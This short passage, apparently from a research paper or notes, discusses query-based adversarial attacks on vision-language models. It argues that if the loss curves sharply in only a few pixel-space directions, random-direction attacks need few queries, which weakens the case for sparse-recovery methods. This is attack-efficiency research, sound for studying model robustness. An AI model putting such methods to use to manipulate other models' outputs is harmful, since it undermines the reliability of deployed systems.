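The curvature argument does apply to image inputs. If the loss of a vision-language model curves sharply in only a few directions of pixel space, the long, mostly irrelevant steps of a random-direction attack do little harm, and the attack needs few queries beyond the r²d that a linear loss would require. That would help the attacker but weaken the case for sparse recovery, whose shorter, more accurate steps are most valuable when irrelevant movement does harm.
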